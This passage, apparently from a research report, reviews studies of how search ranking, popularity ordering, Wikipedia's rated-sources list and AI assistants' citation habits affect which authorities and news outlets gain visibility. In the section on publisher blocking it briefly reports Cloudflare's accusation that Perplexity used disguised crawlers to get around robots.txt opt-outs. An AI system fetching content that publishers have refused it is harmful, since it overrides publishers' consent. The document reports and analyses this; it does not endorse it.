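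The study grew out of a dispute over Google's treatment of its rivals. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for demoting other price-comparison services in its search results while giving its own a prominent box. The effect on a rival depends on how much of its traffic comes through Google and how strongly users respond to position. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 80% of a site's referrals come from Google and 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two positions. If rearranging the results reduces the site's clicks in those positions by about 53%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its traffic.

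The same multiplication shows why a chatbot might have little effect on an established council. If only a tenth of the scholars' inquirers found them through the chatbot, losing 53% of that tenth would reduce their total inquirers by about 5%. The share arriving through the chatbot could be much higher for a council that recruits mainly among young people abroad. Estimating a chatbot's power over an authority therefore requires knowing how else people find that authority.

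The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not apply to the wider public. But the Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop among British users, which suggests the effect isn't limited to this group.

### Why it can help to have few allies

Popularity ranking doesn't always hurt small groups. In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) show that a class of items can attract more clicks in total when it contains fewer items. They consider a list of items divided into two classes, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sites. Some users prefer one class, some prefer the other, and some have no preference. Each user clicks on one item, and the items with the most clicks move to the top of the list.

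The chance of a click depends on an item's position and on the user's preference. The chance is proportional to

β^(M − r) × φ

where r is the item's rank, counted from 1 at the top, and β is greater than 1. If β is 1.2, an item is 20% more likely to attract a click than an otherwise identical item one place below it. The preference φ is the user's liking for a class divided by the number of items in that class, so users who favour a large class spread their clicks over many items.

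Suppose 30 of every 100 readers prefer reformist authorities, 30 prefer traditional ones, and 40 have no preference. If there is one reformist authority and six traditional ones, the reformist authority gets clicks from all 30 reformist readers, while each traditional one gets clicks from about five. The reformist authority rises to the top of the ranking, where it also attracts most of the readers with no preference. If the reformers instead had six authorities and the traditionalists one, the traditional authority would lead, even though each side had the same number of supporters as before.

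Germano and colleagues prove the effect for cases where the two sides have the same number of supporters, most users have no preference, and enough users have clicked for the order to settle. They tested it on 786 paid participants, who each picked one of 20 pictures of cats or dogs. The dog pictures always started at the bottom. In some groups the order stayed fixed, and in others it changed with the number of clicks. The table gives the percentage of clicks that went to dog pictures. Its last column comes from simulations with the same mix of cat and dog lovers in every group.

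| Dog pictures out of 20 | Fixed order | Order by popularity | Simulated order by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% | 47% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% | 60% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% | 75% |

Three dog pictures got far fewer clicks than 17 when the order was fixed, but more than 17 when the order was based on popularity. Eight dog pictures did better still, but that group included an unusually large number of dog lovers. Each group had only about 100 people and ran only once, so its result also depended on who happened to come first. Music Lab's eight worlds show much better how far such accidents can change an outcome. The cat and dog experiment is persuasive mainly because the simulations predict a similar pattern.

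The effect on a minority authority depends on how many bodies compete for the same supporters. If the Assembly is the only reformist body, ranking by popularity may give it more prominence than would be proportional to its 20% of members. If five reformist bodies share those members equally, each has 4%, and all of them may end up near the bottom. When a council splits in two, its combined weight would double under equal weighting, but under popularity ranking both halves could lose their place near the top.

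Strictly proportional weighting avoids both problems, because five bodies with 4% each receive the same total weight as one with 20%. A limit on answer length can bring the second problem back. If reformers make up 40% of a community but are split among five bodies of 8% each, while traditionalists have three bodies of 20% each, a chatbot that names only the three largest bodies will never mention a reformist one. If the reformers merged, their single body would come first in every answer.

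A class with few bodies can still have many supporters. In the experiment, 55% of participants called themselves dog people and only 30% cat people, so the class that gained was the more popular one. Germano and colleagues also simulated a class with a seventh as many supporters as its rival. That class got a larger share of the clicks when it had few items than when it had many, but not necessarily a majority. The effect was stronger when more users had no preference. Most members of a close religious community do have a preference, so such gains would come mainly from outsiders, who may click whatever is at the top.

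By the same reasoning, Germano and colleagues point out that banning some "alternative" news sites could increase the total traffic to those that remain, if many users still want such sites. Similarly, a chatbot designer who excluded four of five reformist bodies as too small or too extreme might make the fifth more prominent than all five had been together.

### What a click leaves out

No one in these experiments joined anything. The median Music Lab participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Downloads were free, and participants could download songs by rival bands too. Following a council may involve paying dues, choosing a school, and arguing with one's parents. Members who did all that because of a chatbot's list would be responding much more strongly than anyone in these studies did.

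The search experiment could not have detected a gradual change of allegiance, because its analysis assumes that the order of results in one search does not affect what a person does in the next. That assumption is reasonable for someone looking up train times, but if a chatbot won followers for the scholars, it would probably do so by making their name familiar over many answers.

Social influence may be stronger outside the laboratory. Salganik and colleagues expected this to be true of music, because real listeners also encounter advertising and reviews, and because participants in their experiment could take part only once and couldn't discuss the songs. Members of a religious community discuss their authorities all the time, and much of that discussion reinforces the loyalties they already have. A study of clicks would count a woman in the scholars' favour if she clicked on their ruling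 because it came first, even if she then asked her mother what the family does.

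## Wikipedia's list of rated sources

The songs and search results in those experiments came with a position or a popularity count, but without anyone vouching for them. On the English Wikipedia, volunteer editors keep a public table, the perennial sources list, that rates how far other editors can rely on particular newspapers, websites and campaigning organisations. Editors describe the table as a summary of their past arguments, much as the chatbot was supposed to copy the three councils' standings. Unlike the chatbot, the list has a public history, so researchers could compare citations before and after a source was rated.

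### How editors rate a source

Editors started the list in 2018 to collect their conclusions about sources that kept coming up for debate. The page for Wikipedia's perennial sources list, titled *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, sets a low bar for entry. Editors generally expect two significant discussions of a source, or one request for comment, which is a formal debate open to the whole community. Most of these debates happen on a public forum called the reliable sources noticeboard, where a discussion can count as significant if just two editors comment on the source's reliability. A source that nobody has questioned stays off the list, so a missing entry is neither praise nor blame. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, counted 356 web domains on the list in September 2021. It has five ratings:

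| Rating | What editors may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it in its areas of expertise | ABC News |
| No consensus | Decide case by case | AllSides |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about a living person | AlterNet |
| Deprecated | Cite it only in exceptional cases, such as for uncontroversial facts about itself | The Daily Caller |
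| Blacklisted | Nothing, because the software refuses to save a link to it | The Points Guy |

One source can have several ratings. Editors disagree about whether the Turkish state news agency Anadolu is reliable in general, but most consider it unreliable on international politics. They rate the technology site CNET separately for three periods, and its worst rating covers the time since November 2022, when it began publishing articles written by AI.

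A request for comment ends when an editor writes a closing statement summarizing what the participants agreed. Other editors treat the statement as authoritative until a newer request for comment overturns it, and anyone who keeps reopening a recent decision risks a complaint about disruption. If nobody discusses a source for four calendar years, editors mark its entry "stale" but generally assume the old rating still holds. A newspaper that has improved therefore keeps its old rating at least until someone starts a new discussion.

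According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, a program called XLinkBot typically removes links to these sources if an unregistered user, or an account less than seven days old, has added them. More established editors usually see a warning, which they can dismiss before saving the edit. If a source is blacklisted, they can't save a link to it unless someone has approved an exception for that link. Editors mostly reserve blacklisting for spam, though some sources are both deprecated and blacklisted.

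A deprecated source also no longer counts towards notability, the test editors use to decide whether a subject deserves an article. A small religious movement that only the Daily Mail had written about would probably not get an article. The rating can thus reduce the visibility of a third party that nobody has assessed.

Some editors think the list is presented as more authoritative than it should be. One editor complained on Wikipedia's perennial sources talk page that the list had grown too long to manage, that some entries rested on discussions more than ten years old, and that others rested on discussions among only a few people.

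### The Daily Mail and the Anti-Defamation League

In February 2017, editors deprecated their first source, the Daily Mail, a British tabloid that then had the largest online reach of any news site in the world, according to comScore. The discussion's closing statement called it "generally unreliable", prohibited most citations of it, and requested a filter to warn editors. Participants had linked to false stories in the tabloid and accused it of inventing quotations. Some opponents of the prohibition replied that it was reliable on certain subjects, and an editorial in The Times suggested that the editors' real objection was to the Mail's opinions.

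The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, a blog post from that week by a long-time observer of the site, supported the decision but warned that such bans should stay rare and must not become a political test. It also reported that volunteers had begun replacing the existing Daily Mail citations but had a long way to go. Editors upheld the decision in 2019, and they usually reuse its wording when proposing to deprecate another source.

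According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, deprecation by itself only makes explicit a status that the source already had under the general rules. This is partly right, since the rules already required a reputation for checking facts, and a strict editor could have removed a Daily Mail citation in 2016 for failing that test. But if editors had generally agreed that the newspaper failed it, few citations would have been left to replace. The page also says that a discussion may change current practice, and it lists raising editors' awareness as one purpose of deprecation. Deprecation may have left the standard unchanged while increasing the number of editors who applied it.

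The dispute over the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, is closer to the case of the councils. Officials and journalists often consult the ADL about threats to American Jews, and other Jewish organisations dispute some of its positions. In May 2024 the list still rated it generally reliable, with a note that some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. A debate that began in April eventually drew 120 editors, who split the rating in three in June. They rated the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but still roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism were not involved. Editors could still use its database of hate symbols to confirm that a symbol existed, but not for the symbol's history.

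The administrator who assessed the debate cited substantial evidence that the ADL had acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation it never retracted. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in source ratings.

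The new entry accurately summarized the June debate, so in that sense the list only recorded a decision, but it was one that editors had just made. James Loeffler, a historian of modern Jewish life, called the decision a "significant hit" to the ADL's credibility. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, thought the real harm would come if journalists also began to ignore the ADL's data. The political scientist Mira Sucharov saw the decision as a sign that the Jewish community needed better institutions, which is the conclusion a rival authority would want people to draw.

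These were academics' first reactions, and nobody seems to have measured whether the ADL lost donors, invitations or trust. It may have gained some support among its own constituency, since dozens of organisations defended it.

### Citations after a rating

Baigutanova and colleagues tested whether ratings changed what editors did. They assembled the history of 4.2 million references to listed sources, including when editors added and removed each one. For deprecated and blacklisted sources, they compared how long references lasted before removal in the year before the source's classification and in the year after. The median time fell by more than two-thirds, and the 75th percentile fell by about two months.

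The share of articles that cited at least one of these 54 "risky" domains also fell, from 0.95% before 2018 to 0.17% in March 2022, or about 11,000 of Wikipedia's almost 6.5 million articles. Over the same period, the share citing any of 791 dubious news sites on a list by the media scholar Melissa Zimdars stayed at 0.65%. A general clean-up of bad sources is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should have reduced citations of the sites on her list too.

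The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Editors choose to rate a source when it is already causing problems, and they might have removed references to it that year without a rating. Among the most-viewed articles, the proportion of risky references had started to fall in 2016, two years before the list existed, which supports the editors' claim that they were writing down an existing practice. The lifespan figures also cover only references that were eventually removed. And because a rating comes with a public argument, a warning filter and often a bot, the study cannot separate the label's effect from theirs.

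The most famous case does not fit the pattern well. Baigutanova and colleagues left the Daily Mail and The Sun out of their main analysis because editors had argued over their status several times. When the researchers included them, references to the two newspapers were mostly long-lived. Removing references to a large newspaper evidently takes far more work than removing references to a fringe website, and a rating is less effective when many editors still disagree with it.

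The study also covers only demotion. It does not compare a source's citations before and after editors rated it generally reliable, which would be the closer parallel to a chatbot that starts consulting a council. The share of articles citing any source on the full list rose from 17.4% to 20.1%, but most of those sources are not in the two lowest categories, and their citations could have grown for many reasons.

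### What a citation in Wikipedia is worth

A randomised experiment has tested promotion, though for scientific papers and not news. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. They grouped the articles by author, branch of chemistry and type of topic, then uploaded a random half of each group in January 2015 and held back the rest. Wikipedia's editors sent some uploads back for rewriting or merged them into other pages, but the researchers still counted these as uploaded so that the editors' choices could not bias the comparison.

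Each new article cited two or three academic papers on average, so the random selection of articles also determined which papers Wikipedia would cite. In the main estimate, papers cited in the uploaded articles received about 91% more citations from other scientists than papers cited in the unpublished articles. Chemistry journal articles published in the following months also became slightly more similar in wording to the uploaded texts than to the unpublished ones. The average shift was tiny, about 2% of the starting similarity, but the number of the most closely related journal articles rose by about 7%.

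The 91% figure is uncertain. It comes from two statistical models for count data, and a third model, ordinary least squares, gives a much smaller estimate that is consistent with no effect. Such a gap can arise when a few heavily cited papers account for most of the difference. There were only 107 observations, and papers cited in the same Wikipedia article are not independent of each other. A second round with 45 articles on econometrics was too weak to show anything, because those pages had fewer than one-thirtieth as many readers as the chemistry pages.

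An older natural experiment makes a large effect more plausible. During a strike at the New York Times, its science reporters continued to choose and write up papers from a medical journal, but the newspaper did not appear. According to Thompson and Hanley, Phillips and colleagues (1991) used the strike to separate the effect of newspaper coverage from the reporters' skill at choosing important papers, and found that coverage itself raised a paper's citations by 72.8% in the first year.

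This is better evidence for the first two links of the mechanism than anything in the search experiments. An outsider's mention made the papers more visible, and members of the profession then cited them, which matters because scientific careers partly depend on citations. Thompson and Hanley admit that some scientists may have cited a paper after reading only the Wikipedia summary. For a council, the equivalent would be a journalist who quotes the scholars' ruling from a chatbot without calling the scholars, who still become better known as a result.

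The change in wording was largest in journal articles from the richest countries and undetectable in those from the poorest. Scientists in poor countries may use Wikipedia less, or may lack the subscriptions to follow up a reference. The topics also came from courses at rich universities. A chemist gives up almost nothing by citing a source. Nobody in the experiment had to decide which of two rival schools of chemistry was entitled to speak for the field, so the follower link remains untested.

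### Labels that readers ignore

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a warning beside a news link puts readers off, as one might expect if a line in an encyclopedia can nearly double a paper's citations. The researchers used a browser extension from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. The extension places a coloured shield next to links in search results and social media feeds, so people see the rating before they click. The researchers encouraged a random group of Americans to install it, surveyed 3,337 people, and had browsing records for 968 of them.

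After three weeks, there was no detectable average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. The surveys were precise enough to rule out even small effects on belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. There was suggestive evidence of a worthwhile improvement among the people who had read the most misinformation. Most people seldom visit unreliable sites, so the average reader had little room to improve.

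These results are compatible with the Wikipedia studies because a reader can ignore a shield without consequence, whereas a colleague or a bot may undo the work of an editor who ignores a rating. When an editor gives in, the source disappears from the article for every later reader, so a rating can change what millions of people see even if a label would not have persuaded any of them.

Even then, the source may lose little direct traffic. Baigutanova and colleagues cite research showing that only 0.3% of visitors to a Wikipedia page click on a citation. An article with 100,000 visits would produce about 300 clicks, divided among all its references. The loss of its share would be negligible to a large newspaper, but a few hundred chemists looking for papers to cite could matter a great deal to an obscure scientific paper.

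### The dispute over bias

In early 2025 the Media Research Center, an American conservative group, accused Wikipedia of effectively blacklisting all right-leaning media. It contrasted deprecated outlets such as Breitbart and Newsmax with The Guardian, Mother Jones and The Atlantic, which editors rate as reliable. The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia is Just a Repackaging of its War* (2025) replied that ratings follow accuracy. The post listed false stories behind several of the demotions, including a Daily Caller report that promoted a fake nude photograph of a congresswoman. It also noted that the Wall Street Journal, The Economist and the Telegraph all have good ratings. The post openly sides with Wikipedia but concedes that the charge of favouring left-leaning sources is not entirely baseless.

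Editors have also deprecated outlets on the left, including Occupy Democrats on the same day in 2018 as Breitbart. These examples show that the rules can apply to both sides, but not that editors apply them equally strictly.

Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, used a dataset of nearly 30 million citations and found that the news sources Wikipedia cites have a moderate but systematic liberal lean, which remained after they controlled for each outlet's factual reliability. This counts against the simplest version of the accuracy defence, in which the lean exists only because reliable outlets happen to be liberal. But editors can only cite what outlets publish, and they may prefer articles that anyone can read without a subscription. A reliability score for a whole outlet is also a crude control. The study measured citations in general,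 many of them older than the perennial sources list, so it cannot show that the ratings caused the lean.

Another problem with the reply that ratings follow accuracy is that somebody has to establish what is accurate. Some of the evidence against the Daily Mail in 2017 came from The Guardian, one of its competitors. An error is easier to prove when a trusted outlet has documented it, so outlets already rated well help decide the ratings of others. The Daily Mail's false stories are still false, but established sources gain an advantage in borderline cases.

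The editors who take part also change over time. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), by the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson, traces how Wikipedia became more hostile to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Editors more sympathetic to fringe views, a group in which Steinsson includes supporters of conservatism, lost disputes over rules and sources and became discontented. Many left, which made the next dispute easier for the other side to win. An encyclopedia may well be better off without people who defend conspiracy theories, but a later vote among the remaining editors would overstate how widely the original community had agreed. It would be wrong to cite that vote as proof that the earlier ratings merely recorded a consensus.

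The dispute has since become political. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify Wikipedia editors whom it accused of abusing their position, and editors have deprecated and blacklisted Heritage as a source. In August 2025 Republicans on the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into organised efforts to slant Wikipedia's articles. That October Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Wikimedia Foundation to explain what he described as left-wing bias, and gave the source ratings as an example. Early in 2026 editors deprecated Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI had launched as a rival. The politicians' interest shows that they believe the ratings have influence, but it is much weaker evidence of that influence than a count of citations.

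Wikipedia's ratings matter partly because of how other companies use Wikipedia. The New York Post, which editors consider generally unreliable outside entertainment, published an editorial in 2025 urging large technology companies to block Wikipedia until it changed its practices. No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it uses the perennial sources list to choose or weight sources, but NewsGuard sells its own ratings to technology companies, including Microsoft, and offers them to AI developers. Wikipedia's ratings can also affect AI systems indirectly, because developers train models on its articles, and editors have already removed many deprecated sources from those articles. Baigutanova and colleagues note that many automated fact-checking systems treat Wikipedia as ground truth.

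A developer who adopted the list directly would probably apply it by web address, since that is the easiest way to filter millions of pages. This works poorly for a source like the ADL, which has three ratings for different topics but only one website. A filter based only on the address would either discard the ADL's research on American hate groups or accept its account of the war in Gaza.

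## AI assistants and the news publishers they cite

Wikipedia's ratings take effect through editors, who add or remove sources by hand, whereas an AI assistant chooses its sources afresh for each question and can link the reader to them. Researchers have measured the effects on news publishers better than on other rival authorities. Unlike the three councils, a newspaper doesn't usually claim to speak for a community, but it does claim to settle questions of fact, and it competes with other newspapers for readers, money and reputation. Researchers have studied which publishers the assistants cite, which ones people then visit, and what happens when a publisher refuses to take part.

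### How an outlet gets into an answer

An assistant can answer a question about the news from what it learned in training or search the web first. If it searches, it typically turns the question into search queries, receives a list of pages, reads some of them, and writes an answer with links. An outlet can drop out at any of these steps. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands become visible in AI search, warns that the displayed links are not a complete record of the pages an assistant retrieved.

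Whether an assistant's search retrieves a page seems to matter most for citation. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that retrieval mattered more than anything on the page itself. Question-and-answer sections, summary boxes and faster loading, which consultants often recommend, were not associated with more citations in comparisons of pages on the same website. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the page feature that best predicted citation was how closely the content matched the question. That study covered pages about business software, so the pattern may be weaker or stronger for news.

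Established names can also reach an assistant's answers through its training data. According to *What Drives AI Citations?*, a well-known brand's visibility depends largely on what the model learned about it in training, while an obscure brand has a consistent position only when the search finds evidence about it. The Council of Elders, which has appeared in books and newspapers for generations, would resemble the well-known brand, and the Assembly's position would depend on what each search found.

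A publisher can also withhold permission through robots.txt, a file on most websites that tells automated visitors, or crawlers, which pages to avoid. AI companies run separate crawlers for training models, building a search index, and fetching a page when a user asks about it, so a publisher can block one kind and admit another. The file is only a request, though the largest AI companies say they honour it. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that when critics noticed ChatGPT never cited the BBC, OpenAI replied that it respects the choice of publishers who don't want their content in its answers.

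Finally, a publisher can sell access under a licence. This makes a publisher's robots.txt file harder to interpret. Digiday reports that some publishers with licensing deals with Meta still block its crawler and deliver their articles to the company directly.

### Who gets the visits

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) is the largest study of the results and covers 8,082 news and media websites from January 2022 to December 2025. SEMrush, a company that sells web-traffic data, supplied monthly estimates of how many visitors each site received from ordinary search results and from five assistants: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation, rated each site's accuracy and politics. All five assistants were available only in 2025, so the comparisons between them use that year.

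Zhou and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each outlet's percentage share of the visits. A hundred outlets with 1% each would give 100, and one outlet with everything would give 10,000. Ordinary search scored 57, while the assistants ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally popular outlets that would produce the same score, which is about 175 for search, 60 for Grok and 21 for Perplexity.

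The assistants mostly concentrate visits among fewer of the outlets that were already large. The largest fifth of the sites received roughly 95% of the visits from every channel, including search, so small outlets had few readers to lose.

Assistants also favour different kinds of publisher from search engines. Newspapers received 23.6% of the visits from search but only 6–13% of those from assistants. Academic journals received 1.7% from search and 10–16% from assistants, while organisations and foundations received 10.9% and 22–34%. The last group is the closest in these data to the councils, since it includes organisations that publish their own positions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newspapers have a smaller share of visits from assistants partly because so many of them block crawlers. But this can't explain all of the organisations' higher share, because removing every newspaper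 from the search figures would raise the organisations' share there only to about 14%.

On average, the assistants sent people to more accurate outlets than search did. On a scale where 0 is best and 10 is worst, the average site reached through an assistant scored between 1.68 and 2.18, compared with 2.50 for search. Anyone who objects to the concentration has to consider that the favoured outlets were somewhat better by this measure. On a political scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), search scored −0.43 and four assistants were within 0.05 of that. Claude leaned further left, at −0.72.

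The traffic figures are estimates, not the publishers' own records. If SEMrush observes few visits from an assistant to a small site, the site may appear to get none, which would exaggerate the concentration. People may also bring different questions to an assistant than to a search engine, in which case some of the gap comes from the users. The data cover only visits, so they omit readers who noticed an outlet's name in an answer but didn't click, as well as any change in subscriptions or trust.

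### What blocking costs, and who gains

News outlets can refuse the recognition that comes with being cited by an assistant if they block its crawlers. By the end of 2025, 2,613 of the sites in the study had blocked ChatGPT's search or page-fetching crawlers at some point, and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity's. Outlets with high accuracy ratings made up between 85% and 97% of the blockers, depending on the assistant, but only 54.5% of the sample. The sources still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity therefore became less accurate and more right-leaning over time.

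Zhou and colleagues compared changes in visits from Perplexity at outlets that had blocked it with changes at outlets that hadn't. Before the blocks, visits to the two groups had moved in parallel, so it is unlikely that the blockers were already in decline. Afterwards, the blockers lost 46–48% of their visits from Perplexity. This is some of the firmest evidence available for the visibility link, although it shows publishers losing visits after giving up recognition they already had, rather than gaining visits from new recognition.

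The loss might have been larger if Perplexity had never used blocked pages. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that the BBC blocks Perplexity but was still its most-cited news source in a British test. Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure, accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity said that it respects the file, but that it also relied on other companies' crawlers and had changed its agreements with them.

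The visits lost by outlets that blocked Perplexity presumably went to other outlets. Zhou and colleagues sorted the outlets into five tiers by size and calculated, for each outlet, the share of its rivals in the same tier that had blocked Perplexity, weighted by their 2022 search traffic. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the outlet's own visits from Perplexity rose by about 52%. The gain was about 17% when blocking rose by the same amount among outlets of similar accuracy, and only 4% when it did so among outlets of similar politics. Almost all of the size effect came from the largest outlets. In the largest tier, visits doubled with a 10-point rise, while the two smallest tiers saw no gain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that displaced readers go mainly to the remaining large outlets, so each outlet that blocks Perplexity leaves the traffic more concentrated.

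The direction of the estimate is plausible, but its size seems too large to be explained by displacement alone. Suppose that outlets with 10% of a tier's visits block Perplexity and lose half of them. If the remaining outlets received all of those lost visits, which make up 5% of the tier's total, they would gain between 5% and 6% on average. A gain of 52% would require the blockers to have been far more prominent on Perplexity than they were in search. A simpler possible explanation is that Perplexity's traffic to large outlets was growing faster than its traffic to small ones during the months when large outlets did most of the blocking. Some of that growth would then be attributed to the blocking, because the statistical model's controls remove growth that all outlets shared but not growth that differed by size. Zhou and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they randomly shuffled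 the outlets' sizes and other ratings. But shuffling would also remove a difference in growth between large and small outlets, so this result is consistent with both explanations.

Sometimes the site that benefits is a plagiarist rather than a rival publisher. In an older test, Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Misrepresents Publisher Content* asked ChatGPT to identify a quotation from a New York Times article about an endangered whale. The Times had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, and ChatGPT credited a website that had plagiarised the article.

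Refusal complicates plural weighting. If the scholars block the crawler, the chatbot's designer can still name them, but she can't report their current rulings from their own site, and the answer will tend to rely on whoever is still available.

### Counting citations instead of visits

Whether a reader visits a publisher's site depends on which links the assistant provides and which of them the reader chooses. Citation audits examine only the assistant's choice. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) covers 24,069 conversations from a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and pick the better answer. The answers came from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity and contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

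The 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cited most received 67.3% of those models' news citations, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The equivalent top-20 shares were 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. The mix of outlets varied more between companies than within them. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix, pairs of models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58, while pairs from the same company scored at least 0.82. This counts against the earlier worry that chatbots with similar training would act like one large chatbot. Someone who used several companies' chatbots would see different selections of outlets, though most people may well use only one.

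A British test found even heavier reliance on single outlets. In late 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news queries to four tools. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited each outlet, and Tobitt gives the share of news links:

| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Share of answers | Share of news links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% |
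| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results, appeared for only 61 of the queries. Citations were not weighted by a news outlet's standing. The BBC, which IPPR describes as the country's most popular and most trusted news outlet, did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. ChatGPT cited the Telegraph in 4% of its answers, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

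The test was small, and another AI model wrote the queries. The Guardian's position also depends heavily on what people ask. In Yang's data from spring 2025, which covered users from many countries asking about all sorts of subjects, it received only 0.6% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated the HHI for each of the four tools IPPR tested and compared the results with British data from 2017. All four were far more concentrated than any older route to the news, including search engines, social media, television, printed newspapers, and direct visits to news websites. Nielsen warns that the comparison isn't like for like, because most of the 2017 figures come from tracking real people and the AI figures from test queries.

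These scores must also be much higher than the ones in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*. The Guardian received 27% of ChatGPT's news links, which alone adds 27², or 729, to the index, and the BBC received 41% of the links in AI Overviews, which adds 1,681. Perplexity's total in the larger study was 475. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues spread the visits over thousands of outlets with different subjects and audiences, whereas IPPR asked for British news, which a few national outlets dominate. IPPR's narrower measurement is the better guide for the councils, because what matters to them is their share of the answers about their own community. An assistant could cite thousands of religious bodies and still cite the same one every time somebody asked about cremation in this community.

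### Less popular sites, more concentrated visits

One large comparison seems to point the other way. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google and compared three sets of sources: those in the ordinary results, those in the AI Overview, and those Gemini used to answer the same query. The sets had little in common, with ordinary results and AI Overviews sharing on average only 18% of the sources that either returned.

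The AI tools relied less on popular websites than ordinary search did. One of the world's 1,000 most popular sites supplied the first ordinary search result for 52.7% of queries, the first source in an AI Overview for 40.0%, and the first source in Gemini for 32.6%. The AI tools were also less likely to use government and educational institutions as sources. Blocking explains part of this, since 21 prominent publishers, including the BBC, the New York Times and Nature, had opted out of Gemini and never appeared in it. But the AI tools still relied less on popular sites after Grossman and colleagues took blocking into account.

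Much of the conflict arises because the two studies count different things. An assistant can cite many obscure sites and still favour a few outlets heavily. If 100 answers each cited Reuters and nine obscure sites that never recurred, the obscure sites would receive 90% of the citations, but each would have only 0.1%, while Reuters would have 10%. If readers clicked mostly on the name they knew, visits would be even more concentrated. Yang found a similar citation pattern in Perplexity's models, which cited 1,430 different news outlets, many of them only once or twice. The studies also differ in scope, since Grossman and colleagues looked at the whole web, including shops and video sites, and at many queries that had nothing to do with news.

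The results on source quality are harder to reconcile. For questions about American politicians, 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Only about half of the sources for these questions had a rating. Zhou and colleagues, using ratings from the same organisation, found that Gemini sent people to more accurate outlets than search did. Readers may skip the dubious links, or Gemini may do unusually badly on politicians. For those questions, it relied more than search did on Grokipedia and on Fandom, a site of fan-written encyclopedias. Neither study settles whether the assistants choose worse sources or whether readers click on the better ones they are shown.

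Grossman and colleagues also found that sites that had opted out of Gemini appeared less often in AI Overviews, although Google says opting out has no effect there. These sites may differ from the others in some way the researchers didn't measure. If the effect is real, an organization that declines one form of recognition could lose another it didn't mean to give up.

### Hospitals and professional bodies

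Medicine has authorities in a stronger sense than journalism does, because professional associations and public agencies issue guidance that doctors are expected to follow. *Authority Signals in Claude AI Health Citations* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,038 citations that Claude gave in response to 3,075 consumer health questions. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, received 24.7% of them, the top ten organisations 57.8%, and established institutions of all kinds 97.8%.

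*Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by an overlapping team, put 100 questions from the same collection to ChatGPT. The top ten sources received 52.8% of the citations, nearly as much as in the larger study, but no single body stood out. Wikipedia had 10.7%, the Mayo Clinic 9.9% and the Cleveland Clinic 9.8%. Professional associations, which resemble the councils most closely because they claim to speak for a whole profession, received 28.4% of Claude's citations and 8.6% of ChatGPT's. Their share was thus about three times as large with Claude, though some of the gap may come from differences in the two studies' size and method.

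Claude cited established institutions whether or not their pages displayed the usual marks of quality, such as a statement that a doctor had reviewed the text. Most of the commercial sites it cited did display one. This would happen if reputation could substitute for visible evidence, so that a newcomer had to prove its quality page by page but the Mayo Clinic did not. It would also happen if commercial sites simply used such statements more often. ChatGPT's sources showed the same pattern.

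Neither study compared the assistants with ordinary search. The Mayo Clinic publishes a large amount of plain-language advice and may have been the first search result for many of these questions anyway. A quarter of Claude's citations is a lot of recognition, but it's unclear how much of it is new.

### Licences and lost clicks

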